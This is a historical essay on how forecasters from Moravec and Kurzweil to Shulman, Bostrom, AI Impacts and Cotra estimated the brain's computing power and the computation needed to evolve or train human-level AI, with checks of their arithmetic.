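On this curve the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2050. (Epoch AI's figure for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 is 1.7 years, nearly double what the curve implies.) The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶, the figure for one brain, late in 2023. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, that would happen around 2028, only about four years later. The acceleration matters much more for later dates. The curve reaches ten billion brains for $1,000 in 2049, but with a constant doubling time that would happen in about 2068.

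Acceleration also makes the brain estimate less important. Kurzweil calculated in 2005 that if his figure were a thousand times too low, the Singularity, his name for a vast expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines, would arrive only about eight years later. If the price of computing halved every two years, the delay would be 20 years.

He had a theory of why progress speeds up as well. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing going on:

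V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

If spending is constant, this gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. The solution he printed is wrong because its exponent contains time squared, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly. The correct solution does give the kind of curve he had fitted. The equations' assumption about knowledge is harder to defend, because it makes learning to design chips depend on how much computing the world does and ignores the work of engineers.

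Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had tried something very similar two years earlier. Both men wrote W for "world knowledge" and V for computer speed, and both gave CMOS, a way of making circuits, as an example of an innovation that multiplies the effect of others. Kurzweil did not credit Moravec where he set out his model. The shared letters, phrase and example are unlikely to be a coincidence, although two people could easily arrive at equations for growth that feeds on itself. Moravec first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which makes speed infinite at a definite date, and he called that "surely too optimistic". Kurzweil instead assumed that each addition to knowledge only adds to speed, and got his acceleration from rising budgets.

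### Copying the software from the brain

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called adequate hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines. Moravec had expected researchers to find the necessary programs once they had fast enough computers, whereas Kurzweil thought they could copy the design from the brain.

In 1992 Kurzweil wrote that magnetic resonance scanners could already pick out single cell bodies and that stronger ones would show individual nerve fibres. He suggested that engineers could scan parts of a brain to learn the general pattern of its wiring and build similar networks or, with more difficulty, scan one person so completely that a computer could recreate them. By 2001 he was proposing to slice up and scan a frozen brain, and then to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. He expected such robots by 2030.

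This argument is also an extrapolation, this time from the resolution and speed of scanners. It can help estimate when a wiring diagram will be available, but not how long it will take to understand it. Kurzweil could point to engineers' earlier successes, such as Watts's auditory models and a Synaptics chip that copied the layout of the retina. But those are regions near the senses, where researchers already knew roughly what the circuits were for, which isn't true of most of the brain.

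Kurzweil also described a way to get the software without scanning a brain. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s, after which they could read all the world's literature. He ranked this below copying the brain, but it is much closer to how language models acquired their abilities.

Kurzweil also came close to estimating how much computation training would take. In his 1992 column, he noted that a human brain spends at least a couple of decades learning before it is very useful. Twenty years at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second comes to about 10²⁵ operations, but Kurzweil didn't calculate this total. In 2001 he was more interested in what happens after training, when one machine can pass everything it has learned to others in seconds.

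### Who was reading whom

Merkle cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for comments. By June 1989, two months before his article came out, Merkle was defending the estimate on a nanotechnology newsgroup. Thomas Donaldson had dismissed a possible tenfold error as "trivia" on a cryonics mailing list and asked what the figure was supposed to mean.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*. He didn't calculate the brain's computing power himself, but took from the same book the estimate that machines would match the brain's hardware in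 ten to forty years.

Vinge also reported that the estimate was far from settled. At a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, most participants agreed with Moravec. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge accepted that in that case the Singularity might never happen. Because he expected many false starts in developing the software, he also thought that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware was well past the brain's computing power.

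Bostrom cited Moravec's retina calculation and used its result, 10¹⁴, as his lower bound. He also quoted Moravec's explanation of why the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at 1 MIPS for decades. His upper bound of 10¹⁷ came from his own synapse count, and he mentioned neither Merkle nor Kurzweil in his discussion of hardware. Unlike Moravec, he based his forecast on the world's fastest supercomputer, which he expected to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to a decade longer to get such a machine.

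For software, Bostrom looked to neuroscience, but he thought AI researchers would need much less detail than a full brain scan provides. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, the area became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom thought this suggested that the cortex relies mostly on a few general learning rules, which a computer could use without copying a finished brain. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years.

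In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ on schedule, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of a breakthrough didn't refute him, because he had allowed an extra decade. But in 2008 he explained that he had only been outlining a case, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

Kurzweil seems to have reached his number separately. The 1992 column gives no source for it, and the only input it shares with Bostrom's sum is 100 billion neurons, which nearly everyone used. He also joined the group late. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, including Moravec, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, but not Kurzweil. The discussion then moved to the Extropians mailing list, used by transhumanists, who hope to use technology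 to overcome the limits of human biology. In February 2001 J. R. Molloy reposted Kurzweil's new essay there in full, under the title "The Singularity is Near". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the transhumanist philosopher Max More names Moravec and Vinge among the writers who shaped his thinking, and "most recently Ray Kurzweil".

Two forecasts can give the same date for different reasons. In 1999 Yudkowsky was also giving 2020, the year by which Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain. When someone on a mailing list asked him on 1 September where the date came from, Yudkowsky replied that it was how long he thought AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He wanted to have it done by 2005. His explanation does not mention the brain's computing power.

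### How much detail to copy

Kurzweil needed a thousand times more computing to copy a person than to match one. Bostrom's 2005 postscript has a similar jump. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a machine doing 22.8 trillion operations a second, and Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a whole brain, a hundred times his old upper bound. (That assumes ten billion neurons. With the 100 billion he had used in 1998, it would be 2 × 10²⁰.)

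*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Sandberg and Bostrom, is a roadmap for building a software model of a particular brain that would behave as the original does. It estimates the computing power needed at each level of detail. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One that follows the spikes of every neuron needs 10¹⁸, and one that also tracks the electrical state of each neuron's branches needs 10²². Simulating individual molecules takes 10⁴³. The lowest and highest estimates differ by 28 orders of magnitude, or 186 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years.

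These are requirements for copying a brain, and an AI might need less computing power. Bostrom had made this point in 1998, writing that neuroscientists can use unlimited computing to model one neuron's chemistry, while an AI needs only the features that affect how the whole network performs, but nobody knew which features those were. At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the cell's metabolism. By the roadmap's figures, an emulation in that range would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a difference of 46 years at the same doubling time.

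## 2004 to 2019: the cost of evolution, AI Impacts, and the route to Open Philanthropy

By 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but no one had built a thinking machine. One possible reason was that forecasters had estimated the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to find its design. Nervous systems evolved by natural selection over more than half a billion years, and engineers who can't work out a design themselves might have to run a similar search.

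### Adding up the brains

Some transhumanists had begun that calculation in the 1990s. In *Infinitely fast computer*, John K Clark told a mailing list that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had added up the computation done by every brain from the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, to the arrival of humans. His total was about 10³⁸ machine instructions, which a factory-sized computer built with nanotechnology could perform in about two years. In *Genius Dogs*, Clark proposed filling a simulated world with simple programs that must solve problems to get food, and letting the better ones leave more descendants.

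Over 570 million years, 10³⁸ instructions comes to about 5.6 × 10²¹ a second for all the animals on Earth. At Moravec's 1998 rate, that is equivalent to only 56 million human brains. When a correspondent guessed that evolution must have taken at least 10⁵⁰ operations, Clark (1998), in *The Singularity*, simply repeated Drexler's figure.

Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius Dogs*, objected that brains don't become intelligent by themselves. Frogs evolve brains that predict the movements of flies because they have flies to catch and tongues to catch them with, so a simulation would need bodies and surroundings too. Finney thought this would add at least four or five orders of magnitude to the computation required, judging by how little of the living world consists of brains.

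In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, counted creatures instead of operations to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. He very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, according to Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, far more than that many creatures could have tried. Baum concluded that evolution had found shortcuts, and that the genome carries a compact program that lets children learn quickly by restricting them to possibilities that make sense.

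The physicist Steve Hsu (2008), in *singularity ai and ieee*, complained that most "naive analyses" covered what it takes to simulate a brain but left out what it takes to evolve one. He wrote that a crude estimate of what it takes to evolve a brain made the prospects for AI look poor even if computers kept improving for a long time, but he gave no number. He proposed to "cheat" by copying the brain that evolution had already made, which was also Kurzweil's plan.

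### A billion years in one

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom worked out in more detail how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. They were testing an argument they traced to Moravec's 1976 essay and, more recently, to the philosopher David Chalmers: since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. In one version, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is fairly easy. In the other, engineers would repeat evolution's search on a computer, so the argument depends on how much computing that needs.

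1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ between them.
2. Adding the other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵ neurons.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Getting through a billion years in one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than life.
4. The machine's speed must therefore be 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron.

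The last quantity depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom took their costs per neuron from the 2008 emulation roadmap. They compared the result with Japan's K computer, then the world's fastest at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and reckoned that ordinary computers had recently taken 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. Their inputs give these figures:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Machine needed, FLOP/s | Years of progress from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
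|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 120 to 130 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 140 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 160 |
| Separate compartments within each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 180 to 190 |

They published a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from the inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher, and they don't explain the difference. This affects their conclusion that even a century of progress would not close the gap. At their rate, a century would take computing power from the K computer's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s almost exactly to 10³¹, the published lower end. The conclusion is right if the lower end is 10³⁴.

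Almost all the neurons in this sum belong to insects. Before farming, fewer than ten million humans were alive, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, about a ten-millionth of the assumed 10²⁵. Shulman and Bostrom knew that the insect figure was generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

They also expected engineers to waste much less effort than evolution did. Natural selection uses a lot of its power on things like immune systems, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often selects against intelligence because big brains use energy and mature slowly. An engineer could select directly for reasoning, and might be able to judge a design without simulating its whole life. They also considered Finney's worry about the environment, without mentioning him, and thought that an artificial world built to reward abstract thought would probably work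 better than a copy of nature.

AI researchers may not need to repeat all of evolution's work. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in 2008 that the important discoveries for AI lie in nervous systems. If so, they could leave out the billions of years before animals, and the single-celled organisms that outnumber insects by more than eleven orders of magnitude. Baum disagreed because he thought evolution had made some of the relevant discoveries earlier, in how the genome is organised.

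Nobody knew how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom said it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Given their published range, the K computer might already have been powerful enough to evolve a mind, or a sufficiently powerful machine might be 150 years away. This is a poor basis for a date, but a useful warning that finding a design can take more computation than running it, by a factor far larger than all the disagreements about synapses.

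Bostrom reused the calculation in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought his views on AI to a wide audience. The figure of 10²⁵ neurons has since appeared in popular explainers, such as one from PsyPost.

### The luck of having evolved

Even a perfect count of the computing done on Earth might understate what it takes to evolve intelligence. If intelligent life arises on only one in a thousand planets that have life, an engineer should expect to run a search as long as Earth's about a thousand times before it succeeds. The odds could be far worse, and people could not tell from their own existence, because anyone who asks lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and their extreme example is a success rate of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

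How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There should be many more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so under this assumption our existence is strong evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to settling the matter almost without looking at biology. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. They then learn little about how easily intelligence evolves from the fact that their own ancestors evolved it, and they need other evidence.

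Animals that became clever independently provide some evidence that evolution can reach their level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives octopuses, crows and elephants as examples. Humans would have been here to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. The later steps to human intelligence might still be improbable. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the biological record rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could be very hard to evolve, but is still compatible with its being very hard.

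### Who calculated 10⁴³?

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called "Somebody on the Internet" claims, in "2006 or thereabouts", that evolution used 10⁴³ computer operations to produce the human brain. The character got this figure by adding up the computing done by all brains before modern humans, and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact figure and remembers only that it was "10^40-something".

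Drexler's sum, as Clark reported it, is the closest match in method because it also counts every brain before humans. Yudkowsky was active in the same circles by the late 1990s. But the sum is 10³⁸ and about ten years too early, and Clark used it to argue that evolving an AI would be practical. Adding Finney's four or five orders of magnitude for bodies and surroundings gives 10⁴² to 10⁴³, a striking coincidence. However, Finney never made that calculation, and the person Yudkowsky describes counted only brains.

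The other candidates fit less well. Hsu's post has the right conclusion and nearly the right date, but no figure. Baum's range reaches 10⁴⁰, but he was counting creatures. Shulman and Bostrom published too late, and their figures are speeds for a machine that runs for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected lower end of 10³⁴ FLOP/s amounts to roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. (*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10⁴¹ FLOP.) The source of 10⁴³ remains unidentified. Yudkowsky's recollection is reasonable evidence that people were making this kind of argument in the 2000s, but the number itself shouldn't be relied on.

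### AI Impacts and the study of progress

Shulman and Bostrom recommended Katja Grace's 2010 review of observation selection effects. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published her *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. To find out how much of computers' improvement came from better algorithms and how much from faster hardware, Grace collected performance records in areas including chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, logic puzzles, physics simulation and machine learning. The data were noisy, but gains from algorithms had generally been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and had mostly come in small steps.

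If hardware alone doubles the computing a dollar buys every two years, gains of that size cut the effective doubling time to between 12 and 16 months. A thousandfold gap would then close in 10 to 13 years instead of 20. Moravec and Kurzweil had also expected software to improve, but they had no measured rate to use alongside their charts of computer prices. However, Grace's rates come from tasks where success is easy to measure and working programs already exist. Finding the first program that can do something may follow a different pattern.

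In 2014 Grace and Christiano started AI Impacts, a project that collected evidence on when and how human-level AI might arrive. It operated under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its funders came to include the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Its website consisted of short reference pages, each answering one question. One page listed other people's estimates of the brain's computing power, which ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Another reported that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but that a tenfold gain had recently been taking 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts also compiled old predictions of human-level AI, and Carlsmith later referred readers to its list of forecasts that resembled Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

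Grace and Christiano began another list of technologies, this one of those that had improved abruptly, starting with nuclear weapons. Extrapolation works best when progress is smooth, and Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, thought that progress almost always is. She thought copying a brain might be an exception. She compared it to picking the lock on a store of another civilisation's nanotechnology, because little comes out until the lock opens. Christiano replied that there are many stages between understanding a brain and copying it blindly, and that what researchers learned along the way might speed up AI before anyone had a complete copy.

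### Measuring the brain by its traffic

AI Impacts made its own contribution to the brain estimates by measuring communication. Large computers often spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, so a machine with enough FLOP/s might still be unable to do a brain's work. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. In a brain, the network's points are neurons, its links are synapses, and each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one traversal.

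AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. AI Impacts estimated that existing supercomputers were within about an order of magnitude of that range.

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the brain's TEPS by that ratio gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. (AI Impacts' published upper figure is nearer 3 × 10¹⁷.)

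A trillion divided by 1.7 billion is about 590, so the conversion implies that the brain performs about 590 arithmetic operations for every spike that arrives at a synapse. The result is an estimate based on counting synapses, like Merkle's or Kurzweil's, but with much lower firing rates and many more operations per signal. The figure of 590 comes from how engineers had balanced arithmetic and communication in a few supercomputers, not from neurons, so a different generation of machines would yield a different FLOP/s estimate for the same brain.

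The conversion is safer as a claim that a computer of that design with enough communication for a brain would happen to have 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or more. Treating this as the brain's own computing power requires assuming that brains and supercomputers have the same balance between communication and computation, which AI Impacts did not claim to have checked. The original TEPS figure also depends on a questionable assumption, that following links in a test network is as hard as passing signals around a brain. Much of the brain's wiring is local, which could make the brain's task easier.

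AI Impacts estimated the hourly cost of matching the brain's computing power, which can be compared directly with wages. At 2015 prices, brain-level TEPS cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts' best guess was that the cost would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029. Those dates assume that the price falls tenfold roughly every four years. At the slower rate AI Impacts had found for recent arithmetic performance, this would take between 17 and 52 years.

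### How the question reached Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy made grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Carlsmith writes that his report on the brain grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to the organisation who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei also suggested the names "mechanistic method" and "functional method". Cotra (2020) traces her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, to discussions with Amodei and with Christiano, another technical adviser. Both authors add that their projects broadened and that the conclusions are their own.

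Christiano is the best-documented link to the earlier work. In September 2014, in Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*, he discussed Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to replicate evolution. He gave it as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s sustained for a year, although the 2012 paper's range went four orders of magnitude higher. Christiano guessed that a successful project might be worth $500 billion, enough to rent about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, which would provide 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude between what was needed and what a project could buy, and 35 years at the current rate of progress would reduce it to between 5 and 15. He was most interested in the chance that replicating evolution would be unexpectedly cheap. He wrote that even a 10% chance of its being affordable within 20 years might change how plausible he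 found AI arriving soon.

This is Moravec's three-step argument, but it uses the computation needed to produce a mind instead of the computation needed to run one, and the budget of an enormous project instead of the price of a personal computer. Cotra's report makes the same two substitutions. Christiano made this calculation six years earlier, in a discussion of a book that drew on Shulman and Bostrom, who cited Moravec. He also compared the efficiency of biological and artificial systems. According to *examining evolution as an upper bound for agi timelines*, Cotra used a chart of such comparisons that she credited to Danny Hernandez, working from Christiano's research.

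Carlsmith interviewed Drexler as well as Sandberg and Hanson, and he received comments from Grace and Shulman. AI Impacts gave him unpublished research on how brains and computers compare. He also found its way of thinking about software helpful. It uses a set of curves, each showing the combinations of hardware and software quality that would produce the same performance.

One of Cotra's figures may be another trace of AI Impacts. She credits Carlsmith with the figure that each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, but the averages he used were about 0.1 to 1. The range of 0.1 to 2 is the one behind AI Impacts' TEPS estimate, and she may have picked it up through Carlsmith's report. The match is weak evidence at most, because the range is round and anyone reading the same neuroscience could have arrived at it.

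The case for a separate start rests mainly on Amodei. He had trained as a biophysicist and recorded signals from neurons in the retina, so he didn't need Moravec to tell him that the retina was a well-understood part of the brain. He also worked where people were measuring how much computing it took to train neural networks. In 2018 he and Hernandez published estimates of the computing used to train well-known AI systems, and Carlsmith took his example of the ResNet-152 image classifier from them. Cotra also needed a formula for how much data a network requires as it grows, which machine learning researchers had obtained by training many networks of different sizes. She could not have got it from Moravec, Kurzweil, Shulman or Bostrom.

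Neither 2020 report records what Amodei had read before he made his suggestions. He may have rediscovered the ideas independently, borrowed them, or absorbed them without remembering where, as many people in the field must have done by then. Christiano is much less likely to have arrived at them independently, because he had helped found the organisation that was cataloguing the old brain estimates and had publicly worked through the cost of evolution.

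## The 2020 biological anchors report: from running a brain to training one

Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she began the report in May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and had written most of it by July 2020, a month after GPT-3's release. She wanted to help Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. If transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, the organisation could aim its grants at existing companies and methods. If it was certain to take longer than 30 years, slower work such as supporting high-school students who might matter later would make more sense.

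In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra described the older forecasts as the work of "Marvin Minsky, and Ray Kurzweil, and that crew". She thought their dates were too early because the forecasters underestimated how much computation it would take to find the program that a computer as powerful as the brain would run. She believed her report was the first thorough public treatment of that problem, although others might have covered it "very briefly". This somewhat understates the work of Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote a whole paper on the computation needed to repeat evolution's search, but they didn't estimate the computation needed to train a neural network or turn their figures into a forecast.

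Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she estimated when a project could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it. She thought transformative AI might arrive sooner, if several specialised models did the job together, or later, if developers could afford the computing but lacked suitable data.

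### From the brain to the model

Cotra first estimated the brain's computing power. Her central estimate, based on Carlsmith's report, was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A synapse receives a signal about once a second, and she counted each signal as one to ten FLOP. Processing inside the neurons could add to this, but synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so a neuron's internal processing would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's to change the total much. Merkle and Kurzweil used the same mechanistic method, though Kurzweil assumed a much higher firing rate.

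Cotra looked for a model that used ten times as much computing as the brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had looked for a computer equal to it. She reasoned that a transformative model needn't do everything a person can, which might save a factor of ten. But engineers' designs tend to be worse than evolution's, and she allowed a factor of a hundred for that. Her example was the eye, which is smaller than a camera, resolves more detail and takes much less energy to make. She pointed out that the comparison depends on what one measures. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to manufacture.

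The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. A person reads roughly three or four words in a second, so for a language model it is the time taken to process that many words. The unit lets a forecaster compare a model with a brain even if the model runs thousands of times faster than real time.

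Next, Cotra needed the number of parameters, the adjustable weights that training sets, because larger models need more training data. Typical neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a transformative model running at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, judging by how often synapses receive signals, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, towards the high end, because developers would try to keep the number of parameters down. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

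That is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but the match doesn't confirm anything, because the model's computing power comes from a count of synapses. The number of passes per second is also based partly on how often synapses fire.

### The cost of training

Cotra's formula for training compute is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computing the model does in one subjective second, 10¹⁶ FLOP.
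- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass, on average, before one training example shows whether a small change made the model better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α set the number of training examples for a model of a given size. Cotra drew on machine-learning theory and on experiments with existing networks, and in a worked example she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

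With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many examples. K × P^α comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter. The horizon then determines how long each example lasts. Here are the sums for typical values of a short and a long horizon:

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one example (H) | 32 seconds | 1 year (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) |
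| Number of examples | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total experience | 660 million years | 650 trillion years |
| Training compute | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP |

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which she called optimistic. At that price, an hour of brain-level computing would have cost $36, and an hour of running the transformative model $360. Training the model would have cost $2 quadrillion even with a short horizon, more than 20 times annual world output. A forecaster who looked only at the cost of running a brain could have concluded in 2020 that the hardware for AI was already affordable.

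Cotra's printed medians don't quite agree with these sums. They are about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁸ for long ones, and the short-horizon median is a twentieth of the figure in the table. Her model uses probability distributions for the inputs instead of single values, which may explain some of the difference but not the spacing between the medians. The three cases differ only in the horizon, and their typical horizons are about 1,000 times apart, so the medians should be too. Cotra's are more than 3,000 times apart, while those in Epoch AI's summary (10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷) are only about 300 times apart. When Cotra released the draft, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Errors of this size move the forecast by a few years at most.

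### How long does a model wait for feedback?

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. The older forecasts have no equivalent, since they don't cover how a machine would learn.

Short horizons suit work that comes in small, repetitive pieces. When a language model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked almost immediately. To automate a customer-service line, a developer could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of calls, and then on people's ratings of its replies. The model could learn most of what it needs, such as how to write a sensible sentence, without waiting for the end of a call. Cotra thought models trained this way could probably automate more than 5% of the work people do, measured by its economic value, or make it much more efficient.

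Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how much training neural networks need. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. A professional human player needs a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write a learning method that good by hand. They would have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this for animals over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes months or years to see which of two similar animals learns better, it might take as long to see which of two similar models does.

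She tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed that the model was somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that one attempt took an hour. Her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. (The printed equation raises 10¹¹ to the power of 0.8, but her answer matches 3 billion, the parameter count, raised to that power.) Nobody had spent that much on such a model, so the lack of one in 2020 was no evidence that the method wouldn't work.

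Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be shorter than evolution suggests. People can reward a model for steps they know will help later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about 20, because its fast reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

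If training mixes examples with short and long horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's examples, the possible horizons rise in steps of ten from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the training examples uses the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder uses the next shortest, and so on. When q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. When q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, and no experiment in 2020 could determine which value was closer. Cotra at first thought that long-horizon examples would account for most of the computation, but ended up very uncertain.

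She divided the possible horizon lengths into three anchors, treating every order of magnitude within each as equally likely. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium ones from 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and long ones from a million to a billion seconds (32 years). The long range must start at a million seconds to have the one-year median stated in the report. The report instead gives its lower end as 8.8 hours, which is the midpoint of the medium range on a log scale.

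### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula and the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through the brains themselves. With so few parameters, the model needs far fewer examples, though Cotra assumed that each example would last one to 32 years. Her median estimate for training compute was 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

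Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon. It would do millions of operations per parameter, while existing networks do no more than about a hundred, so its designers would have to know much more about how the genome builds a brain. Her video-game example gave another reason for doubt. Mice have a genome about as long as ours, and a game-learning model with a parameter count based on that length would have cost only a few million dollars to train. Yet researchers had tried to build models that learned complex new skills quickly and hadn't succeeded.

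For the lifetime anchor, Cotra calculated how much computing a brain does while a person grows up and reaches peak productivity, which she put at about age 32:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

AlphaStar had already used about 10²³. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, for several reasons. Existing models needed hundreds or thousands of times as much experience as one human lifetime provides. Babies may also be born with a feel for faces, language and physical objects, which a model would have to learn. And she thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing something than running it. In Christiano's comparisons, human products typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, a bigger gap than in the energy needed to run them. Cotra called her choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary, and gave the distribution a long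 tail towards higher values.

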